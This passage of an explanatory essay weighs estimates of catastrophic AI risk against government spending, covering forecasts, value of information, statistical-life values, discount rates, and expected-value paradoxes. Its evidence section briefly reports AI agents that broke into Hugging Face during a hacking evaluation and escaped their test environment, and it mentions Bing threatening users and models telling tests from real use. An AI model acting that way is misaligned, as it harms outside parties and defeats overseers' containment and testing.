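The weak point of this calculation is the prior. If the official had started from 1 in a million, with the same standard deviations, the mean would have been about 0.02% instead of 0.5%. The Census Bureau can check its model against thousands of counties, but the official can't check the prior this way because there is no comparable set of civilisations that developed advanced AI.

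### The case against using the numbers at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would object to both the prior and the expert's figure. In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, none of which works for extinction from AI.

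A forecaster can reason from a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as a car insurer's accident records. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a reliable model. This partly works for asteroids, because scientists can use physics and data from thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur. Models of AI rest on much shakier assumptions, for instance that a machine would need about as many computations as a human brain, and they don't cover loss of control.

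That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the 2022 persuasion tournament, where the AI experts' 75th-percentile estimate of the chance of extinction was at least 100 times the superforecasters' 25th-percentile estimate. The participants' written reasons contained no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider them the same sort of speculation anyone might offer.

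A good track record would not settle whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. But their scores would differ only slightly, and only on very unlikely events. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the better forecaster would be ahead under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

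They also suspect that the published figures are too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to join the fields that produce the forecasts. And they argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

One reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a claim about probabilities that nobody can measure. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why governments shouldn't equally insist on policies that would help if the risk is high.

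The shrinkage calculation suggests another reply, since it gives an unreliable estimate little weight without bringing the answer down to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly respond that the prior is invented too, but a finance ministry still has to choose a sum, and calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, only a vaguer one. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a survey median as a measurement. It is a weaker reason to keep probabilities out of budgets altogether, especially as their political argument concerns restrictions. A bigger budget for a testing centre costs taxpayers money but doesn't stop anyone from building anything.

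By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were planning to collect their own evidence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will test, among other things, whether AI can carry out open-ended AI research. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate the research that improves it, and want early warning. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. The three researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. This fits the advice in the 2024 essay, because spending on resilience can be justified over a wide range of risk estimates.

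### Paying for better evidence

Economists can put a price on such research. The value of information is the improvement in a decision that an official can expect from learning more before she makes it:

Value of a study = expected net benefit of deciding after the study − expected net benefit of deciding now

Suppose a protection programme costs $2 billion. It would prevent $10 billion of expected losses if the alarmed experts are right, and almost nothing if the sceptics are right. An official who gives the alarmed experts a 10% chance of being right expects a benefit of $1 billion, so she turns the programme down. If a study could settle the question, there is a 10% chance that it would lead her to fund the programme, for a net gain of $8 billion, so the study is worth up to $800 million. If the study would detect a real danger only half the time, and never raise a false alarm, it is worth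 $400 million. If no possible result would change her decision, it is worth nothing for this purpose.

Britain has paid for some evidence of this kind. Narayan's answer also described the Alignment Project, a consortium that UK AISI runs to distribute up to £27 million for research into making AI systems pursue the goals people give them. According to a House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate, the government also commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to study how to prepare for a loss of control over AI. RAND recommended that governments and developers first agree on what "loss of control" means and how to detect it; without that agreement, officials have no settled standard for what would count as proof.

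Research is worth less if the answer comes too late. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, whereas major laws typically take years. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

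Waiting may not produce the evidence. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what went wrong in training and internal testing but keep much of it private. Outsiders can't repeat the work because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a reassuring test result may be weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

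Casper and colleagues go further and argue that the available evidence is biased towards reassurance. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also measure what is easy to measure, and an unprecedented failure leaves no data until it happens. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even if each launch had a one-in-ten chance of failing, nine successes in a row would occur 39% of the time.

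Casper and colleagues argue that how a government should treat thin evidence depends on the kind of rule it is considering. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for instance by requiring them to register large models or report incidents. Thin evidence is a reason to adopt these rules, because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. In February 2025 the UK and the US each had only one, a government AI institute.

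"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" is less convincing on costs. It calls the downside of excess paperwork "practically negligible", but a government that requires incident reports also has to pay people who can understand them. The paper compares calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. That history gives officials good reason to check who is asking for more proof, but it doesn't show that any particular request is unreasonable.

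The source of the evidence seems to matter. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US regulators, found that commenters from universities, government and civil society supplied more research and legal citations than other commenters did.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, addresses the same dilemma. It warns that waiting for stronger evidence could "even make mitigation impossible" if AI advances suddenly, and it recommends mechanisms that actively and frequently generate evidence. Later that year Newsom, who had vetoed the earlier bill for lack of evidence, signed a law that would help produce it by requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

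### What the evidence of 2026 changes

Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control. Since then, a real incident and a government test have provided more direct evidence.

In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of its AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In December UK AISI published a test in which AI models broke into a simulated company network. Simulations are imperfect stand-ins for real networks, which usually have people defending them.

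To see what this evidence bears on, it helps to split a catastrophe into stages, each conditional on the ones before:

P(catastrophe) = P(dangerous capability) × P(harmful use or loss of control) × P(defences fail) × P(mass deaths)

For cyberattacks, the UK test is direct evidence about the first factor. The Hugging Face incident bears on the second, because the agents did something harmful that nobody had asked them to do. It also bears on the third, because nothing kept them inside their test environment. The UK test and the incident both make it more plausible that AI will cause a very costly cyber disaster. They also weaken any argument for a small safety budget that depends on developers being able to reliably contain their agents during testing.

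Neither provides much evidence about the last factor, or about AI-assisted bioweapons. The break-in also falls short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. How far it should raise an estimate of extinction depends on how much likelier such an incident is if the danger is high than if it is low:

new odds = old odds × P(incident if danger is high) / P(incident if danger is low)

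If the incident is four times as likely when the danger is high as when it is low, an estimate of 0.5% rises to about 2%. But someone who already expected AI agents to break out of a test eventually, and people to stop them before they killed anyone, has little reason to change her estimate.

An agency that wants money to test hacking abilities or contain AI agents can now cite observed events, so it no longer needs a probability of extinction. A request based on extinction still depends mostly on judgments about the later stages, for which there is about as little evidence as there was when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay.

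## Cost-benefit analysis and what it says to spend

Once an agency has estimated the danger, it still has to show that protection is worth the cost. In cost-benefit analysis, officials express the harm in money so that they can compare the deaths a programme would prevent with what it costs. Published analyses for AI have produced very large sums. One supports a $400 billion package against AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and another arrives at more than a seventh of US GDP every year.

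### What a small cut in risk is worth

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is what people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, expressed per death prevented. Suppose a safety measure would lower the chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 people. On average it would prevent one death, though nobody could say whose. If each person would pay $1,420 for the measure, the group would pay $14.2 million, so the VSL is $14.2 million. The VSL is not what a particular person would pay to escape certain death.

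To value safety, economists either ask people what they would pay for it or look at what they do, such as whether they buy smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley write in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies rely mainly on wages, while European agencies tend to rely on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page updated in March 2026, gives a value of $14.2 million per statistical life for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The value has risen with prices and also with real incomes, because richer people will pay more for safety.

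An agency can also decline to price the deaths. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of limiting fine particles and ozone. The agency's reason, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), was that the old figures had conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. The EPA will still estimate the cut in emissions, and its administrator, Lee Zeldin, told critics that it would still consider lives saved, according to ABC News. An agency that finds these benefits too uncertain to price, after decades of research on deaths from air pollution, would struggle to price protection against AI catastrophe.

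### Discount rates and who has to use them

Agencies value a benefit less the longer people have to wait for it. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which they mark it down. For a rate r and a wait of t years:

Present value = future benefit / (1 + r)^t

| Yearly rate | $1 million in 10 years | $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $508,000 | $1,150 |
| 3% | $744,000 | $52,000 |
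| 2%, falling for distant years | $820,000 | about $150,000 |

The choice among these rates changes the result by less than a factor of two over ten years, but by more than a factor of 100 over a century. The rate therefore matters far more to someone worried about AI in 2100 than to someone worried about the next decade.

The 3% and 7% rates come from the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the regulatory manual of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In November 2023 OMB replaced it with a version that set a default rate of 2% and dropped the 7% rate, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that the draft had proposed 1.7%. For distant effects, OMB's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023) set rates that fell from 2.0% for the years through 2079 to 1.1% for 2164–2172.

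The discount rates in the schedule fall because future interest rates are uncertain. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A dollar due in a century is worth 37 cents today at 1% and less than a cent at 5%, for an average of about 19 cents. That average corresponds to a single rate of 1.7%, well below the 3% midpoint. OMB did a more elaborate version of this calculation with 100,000 simulated interest-rate paths.

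The economist Joseph Cordes, one of OMB's peer reviewers, was not fully persuaded. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026), he objects that the shape of such a schedule depends heavily on assumptions about the uncertain rates, and that OMB did little to justify those assumptions. He also thinks even 2% may be too low, because OMB based it partly on years when monetary policy was deliberately holding interest rates down.

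The new version lasted less than 15 months. A January 2025 White House order required OMB's director to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, which Cordes describes as the governing document in February 2026. American regulators are therefore using discount rates of 3% and 7% again.

Neither version ever applied to budgets. OMB's *Public Comment on Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2023) explains that a separate manual, Circular A-94, covers the analysis of federal spending. A-94 is guidance for executive agencies and doesn't bind Congress either. OMB also publishes yearly discount rates under A-94, including a 2026 rate of 1.6%, after inflation, for ten-year projects. *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026) restricts those rates to cost-effectiveness comparisons and lease-or-buy decisions. They don't apply to regulatory analysis or to benefit-cost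 analysis of public investment.

HM Treasury's manual, the Green Book, covers spending proposals as well as regulation. The British discount rate is 3.5%, which Cordes splits into 1.5% for impatience and 2% for economic growth, because people expect to be richer later, when an extra pound will benefit them less. At that rate, £1 million in ten years is worth £709,000 today.

### The $400 billion package

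Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they care only about people alive today. They avoid arguments based on the value of all future generations, which could justify sacrifices that no electorate would accept. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

The calculation starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. If the risk is constant over the century, that comes to about 1.85% per decade.

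Their package of countermeasures consists mostly of protection against pandemics.

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic measures from the Biden administration's 2023 budget | $176.4 billion |
| A national network to detect new pathogens in water and wastewater | $122.4 billion |
| A bigger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
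| AI safety and governance research | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley use $400 billion, to be on the safe side, and assume that the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1pp. The rest is arithmetic:

- A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by 0.1pp × 5/9, or about 0.055pp.
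- For 330 million Americans, that is 0.00055 × 330,000,000 = 181,500 fewer expected deaths.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% for ten years, they are worth $1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

The package would cost about $1,200 per American and be worth almost $2,000. Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose most of the inputs to be unfavourable to it. They value a statistical life at $7 million, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range for 2021, and use a 7% discount rate, the highest official one. They also assume that taxpayers pay everything at the start and get all the protection at the end. They leave out foreigners' lives, much as regulators following the 2003 circular focus on Americans and report effects abroad separately. They estimate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive,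 and that this share is worth $517 billion.

The case for the package is most vulnerable on the assumed 0.1pp reduction in risk, because nobody has measured how much the package would reduce it. The package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06pp (400/646 × 0.1pp). To get the same result by changing another input, a critic would have to lower the VSL to $4.3 million or raise the discount rate above 12%, and few government economists would do either.

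Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1pp figure with a thought experiment. They imagine an enormous set of worlds that differ only in the things we are uncertain about, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This clarifies what 0.1pp means but gives no evidence that the money would achieve it. They acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail than their chapter had room for. They think 0.5pp is a better estimate, and with that figure, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

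The case looks weaker by the standards health systems use. Health economists often value treatments by the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a year of life in full health. At $100,000 per QALY, the same 0.1pp cut is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At $50,000, a threshold American researchers have cited since the 1990s, it is worth half that, so the package as a whole costs more than it is worth. Shulman and Thornley reply that many of the individual measures would still be worth their cost at $50,000, and that neither this threshold nor the £20,000 to £30,000 recommended by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has a principled basis.

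AI gets at most $10 billion of the $400 billion total, so the total is a poor guide to AI spending. To justify $10 billion, the AI research would need to cut the risk by 10/646 × 0.1 percentage points, which is about 0.0015 points, or 1 in 65,000. If Ord's 10% is spread evenly over the century, AI carries a risk of about 1% this decade, and the research would need to remove less than a five-hundredth of it. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% by 2100, from the Forecasting Research Institute's 22-person exercise, comes to roughly 0.015% per decade. The research would then need to remove about a tenth of the risk, which is demanding but not absurd.

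Still, the AI spending needs its own justification, since a package can pass as a whole while part of it is wasted. The pandemic measures have firmer support because pandemics have a historical record that AI catastrophes lack. Shulman and Thornley argue that these measures would pay for themselves by reducing the risk of pandemics about as bad as Covid-19, which occur roughly once a century.

### Looking for the best amount

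Shulman and Thornley test whether one package is worth buying. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, whose 1% starting estimate came up earlier, looks for the best amount to spend, where another dollar of protection is worth as much as the dollar of consumption people give up for it.

In the model that Jones builds, a typical person has income y, spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of the period, AI causes extinction with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If she survives, the rest of her life is worth V. She chooses x to make this as large as possible:

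u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction she gets from consumption and β is a discount factor. At the best x, the satisfaction she loses by consuming one dollar less equals the expected gain from the risk reduction that the dollar buys. Economists call this the first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

With some rearrangement, it gives the share s of income to spend:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

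The last term, v, is the value of her remaining life measured in years of consumption. Jones uses a VSL of $10 million and yearly consumption of $56,000, so v is about 180. He sets the risk δ at 1%. The remaining term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones thinks it plausible that this is at least 0.01. Therefore:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

For a fuller answer, he needs a curve that links spending to risk:

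δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αx)

The starting risk is δ₀, and φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove, which Jones sets at half. The parameter α determines how quickly spending reduces the risk. Jones chooses it by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's gross domestic product (GDP) on the problem. He calls this fraction ξ and also sets it at half. With a period of ten years, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year, or around $4.6 trillion for the United States, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

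Halving the starting risk lowers optimal spending to 8.3% of GDP. If money could remove only a fifth of the risk, the optimum is 5.9%. More effective spending doesn't always justify a bigger budget. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk instead of half, the optimum falls from the baseline to 12.5%, because less money is needed.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs, such as a starting risk anywhere between zero and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. It fell between zero and 1% of GDP, where any realistic budget for AI safety would be, in fewer than 2% of the runs. These percentages are shares of the assumptions he sampled, not the odds that spending on AI safety is worthwhile.

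### When the answer is zero

Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar costs more satisfaction than it returns. In the model, this happens when u′(y) is greater than −δ′(0) × βV. The slope of Jones's curve at zero spending is −αφδ₀, and α is roughly ξ × T, where T is the length of the period in years. The condition then becomes:

ξ × T × φ × δ₀ × W < 1

W is the value of remaining life at the end of the period, again in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 120 instead of 180, because people will be ten years older by then and he discounts the future by 1% a year. With his baseline values:

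0.5 × 10 × 0.5 × δ₀ × 120 = 300 × δ₀

This is below 1 when δ₀ is below 0.33%, or 0.24% with the exact formula for α. Respectable estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100, for example, is far below it once converted to a single decade. In this model, optimal spending is zero at that estimate and 15.8% of GDP if δ₀ is 1%.

Another reason to distrust these figures, at least in the March 2025 draft of the paper, is that the spending exceeds the value of the risk reduction. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 per person. This lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones values removing the entire 1% risk at $100,000 per person, so in the model people pay more than that to remove a third of it.

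The problem seems to be the units. The draft measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the satisfaction from the whole ten-year period as if it were one year's, so it includes only a tenth of the cost of spending. With the full cost included, the risk must reach about 2.4%, ten times the draft's threshold, before any spending is worthwhile, and the best amount at a 1% risk is zero. The 1.8% from the short formula becomes 0.18% a year if the spending lasts a decade, which is still about $50 billion a year.

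Even after that correction, AI safety research could still be worth its cost, because the result depends on how much the spending reduces risk. Jones bases his curve on a guess about what some $29 trillion would achieve, and that curve also determines the effect of the first dollar. On that curve, $10 billion would lower the risk of extinction by only about 1 in 830,000. The AI research that Shulman and Thornley consider would have to lower it by 1 in 65,000 to break even, about 13 times as much. Neither figure rests on observed results, and the first few billion dollars could easily reduce risk much more than a curve fitted to spending on the scale of the whole economy implies.

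Other readers have noticed how much the result depends on this assumption. At the conference where Jones presented the paper, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put two question marks above the 0.01 in his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (Lashkari, 2025). A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about the paper, asked what Jones had assumed about the risk reduction per dollar. The commenter also pointed out that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. If some of them are right, part of the money could raise the probability of catastrophe, and that part would not be worth spending however highly lives are valued.

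### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones draws a rough comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade or two is at least that high, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

But the 4% was lost output, mostly because people stayed at home and businesses closed. No legislature weighed it against the deaths it would prevent. Jones concedes that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount, and that the pandemic was short. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he had used an early mortality estimate of 0.44% to calculate that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic. That figure is much larger because it measures what people would pay to escape the danger rather than what they lost while coping with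 it.

The 0.3% also means different things in the two cases. In a country of 340 million, a 0.3% death rate from Covid-19 and a 0.3% chance that AI kills everyone both come to about a million expected deaths. But during the pandemic people were visibly dying, and anyone who stayed at home immediately lowered their own risk. Lashkari notes that the costs of fighting the pandemic were also well defined, whereas it is less clear what investment against AI risk would involve.

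### What governments have paid to prevent extinction

In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's chapter, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly against AI risk but doubts that the value of a statistical life (VSL) is the right measure. She points out that Jones has to value extinction as the sum of all the individual deaths, whereas official VSLs come from car safety and dangerous jobs, where most other people survive. A country that spends on safer roads also keeps nearly all the benefit, while one that prevents extinction shares the benefit with everyone else on Earth.

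She tests the yardstick on asteroids, which could also wipe out humanity. By her generous estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion on planetary defence, which has cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. For 340 million people, that is about 4,100 expected lives saved, at a cost of roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's benchmark for the same purpose is $7.5 million per life.

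Chevalier's estimate is probably too low, because she counts a "city-killer" asteroid that hits the United States as if it would kill every American. Excluding those smaller asteroids raises the estimate to about $1.2 million per life, still a small fraction of the value regulators use. Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or that they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. The second explanation seems more likely, because 60% of American adults in a 2023 Pew survey she cites wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority. If that explanation is right, past spending is evidence of what legislatures will approve, but little evidence of what protection is worth.

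### Counting what AI is worth

Neither calculation includes the benefits people would lose if protection delayed AI, which are part of the cost of protection. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect AI development. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that nobody will do this because AI is too valuable.

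In an earlier paper, Jones had asked how much extinction risk those benefits could justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for every year it runs. It is worth running until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the ratio of growth to risk:

v = g / δ = 10% / 1% = 10

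He puts that value at about 6 in the United States today. It rises as people get richer, because each extra purchase adds less to their lives while they have more to lose by dying. How quickly it rises depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks.

With logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, a 10% rise in income always adds the same satisfaction. The value of life then reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years, and society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If satisfaction levels off faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), society should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the AI is twice as dangerous, at 2% a year, the ratio of growth to risk is 5, below the starting value of life of 6, and nobody should switch it on. Jones describes the 1% and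 2% as "completely made up", but they show how much small differences can change the result.

The cautious results weaken if AI also helps people live longer. Extra wealth matters less and less to people who are already rich, but a cure for cancer prevents deaths, which are also what make extinction so bad. Jones finds that large risks could then be worth taking even for people who would refuse them in exchange for money. However, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds economic growth from sources other than AI to the model, which weakens the case for accepting high risks because people who will get richer anyway have less reason to gamble.

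These lost benefits may be close to zero for a testing centre or a research grant, which don't have to delay anything, but they could be the main cost of a rule that holds back new models. A delay that cost the United States 1% of one year's GDP would add about $290 billion to the price of protection, 29 times the AI share of Shulman and Thornley's package.

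## Where expected value becomes unstable

A cost-benefit calculation is most useful when small changes in its assumptions change the answer only slightly. For catastrophes, small changes can make an enormous difference when the worst outcomes account for most of the expected loss, or when an analyst multiplies a tiny probability by a huge stake. Governments that face several catastrophes at once can also choose badly if they judge each programme on its own.

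### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Stock prices and the death tolls of pandemics have fat tails, which means that extreme outcomes are much more likely than they would be on a normal curve. Men's heights, by contrast, cluster near the average, and nobody is nine feet tall. For stocks, Phillips-Robins points out that the S&P 500's largest monthly rise between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%, but on a normal curve with the same average and spread it would have been about 16%.

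The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails can overturn ordinary cost-benefit advice. His "dismal theorem" depends on two main assumptions. The first is that people have only limited data from which to judge how widely outcomes can vary. Once they allow for errors in that judgment, even a normal curve turns into a fat-tailed one. The second is that nothing limits the possible damage, and that utility, the economist's measure of satisfaction, falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A common formula with this property is:

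U(C) = C^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

C is consumption as a share of today's level, and η, which measures risk aversion, is above 1. If η is 2, utility is −1 today, −10 at a tenth of today's consumption and −100 at a hundredth.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and that larger falls are less likely in the following pattern:

| Consumption falls to | Probability | Loss of utility | Probability × loss |
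|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1% | 9 | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 0.0625% | 99 | 0.06 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.0123% | 999 | 0.12 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.0039% | 9,999 | 0.39 |
| 1/100,000 | 0.0016% | 99,999 | 1.6 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 999,999 | 7.7 |

The loss grows tenfold from each row to the next, while the probability shrinks more and more slowly. If the table continued forever, the last column would add up to infinity. With a normal curve, the probabilities would shrink faster and faster, and the total would stay finite. Weitzman's theorem is strictly about the expected value of one extra, guaranteed unit of future consumption, which becomes infinite for the same reason. Taken literally, the theorem means society should give up almost everything it has now to protect the future.

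Weitzman avoids the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He derives this minimum from the value of a statistical life. If a life is worth about 100 times a person's yearly consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption. But he thinks the survival of civilisation may be worth far more per person, and a value ten times higher lowers the minimum to 0.1%.

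In the example, a floor of 1% makes the expected loss 0.17, a floor of 0.1% makes it 0.35, and a floor of one millionth makes it 22. All three losses are finite, but they depend heavily on the floor, and nobody knows how to choose it. Shulman and Thornley avoid infinite losses similarly, by putting a finite price on each death. Counting future generations has the same effect as lowering the floor.

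### Nordhaus's reply

The climate economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepted that tail events can matter a great deal but thought Weitzman's theorem needed very strong assumptions. He objected first to its utility function, under which society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus would rather treat the end of all consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

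He also showed that fat tails are not enough to produce an infinite result. If the probability of very low consumption c is proportional to c^k, the expected value of an extra unit stays finite as long as:

η < k + 1

To see how fat real tails are, he examined falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, along with a second set of economic disasters. His estimates of the tail parameter, k, ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. Taking k as 3, he concluded that the infinity would require a risk aversion of at least 4, which he considered higher than people normally show.

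This is less reassuring than it looks, because Nordhaus's lowest estimate brings the threshold down to about 3.3 by the same rule. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) reports that economists use values from 2 to 5 or higher. Nordhaus's data also contain no global catastrophe, so a country whose economy collapsed in those years could still trade with other countries or get aid from them.

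His objection about policy matters more for budgets. Weitzman's theorem describes how bad the future might be but leaves out anything a government could do about it. It therefore concerns the total risk, p₀ × L, whereas a budget depends on the benefit, (p₀ − p₁) × L. The benefit can be stable even when the total risk is not, for instance if the tail consists of asteroids too large for any programme to stop.

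Nordhaus suggests testing whether an estimate is stable by including increasingly rare events. An official setting building rules near an earthquake fault, for example, could start with the worst earthquake expected in 100 years, then repeat the analysis for 1,000 and 10,000 years. If the safe distance from the fault stays near 100 metres, the tail hardly matters. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the calculation has no stable answer.

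Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was much more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular model. Nordhaus's criticisms don't refute the weaker claim that the worst outcomes can dominate a finite calculation. Some people conclude that governments should use precautionary rules for such risks instead of expected-value calculations.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.998, then 1,000 years with probability 0.997. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of winning it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, her ticket offers 10^50,000 years with a probability of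 less than 1 in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

Each swap seems sensible, yet together they exchange a certain year of life for almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory for ranking gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless: it recommends giving up any sure benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough one.
- It is timid: it sometimes rejects an arbitrarily large increase in a benefit to avoid a tiny fall in its probability.
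- It is non-transitive: it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

Recklessness is nearly the same as what other philosophers call fanaticism. It also applies to losses, so a reckless official would accept many certain deaths to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger number.

The American judge Richard Posner worked through a case of this kind. Some scientists had suggested that a particle accelerator might create a "strangelet", a clump of quarks that could collapse the Earth into a very dense sphere. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about a later accelerator, gives Posner's figures: benefits of $2.1 billion, costs of $1.7 billion, and a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year for ten years. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more.

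- If nothing goes wrong, the accelerator is worth $2.1 billion − $1.7 billion = $0.4 billion.
- The expected cost of the disaster is $600 trillion / 10 million = $60 million a year, or about $0.5 billion over ten years after discounting.
- The accelerator therefore loses about $0.1 billion, and nobody should build it.

If the chance were 1 in 20 million, the accelerator would instead be worth about $0.15 billion. No evidence could distinguish between the two probabilities, because ten safe years would be almost certain under either.

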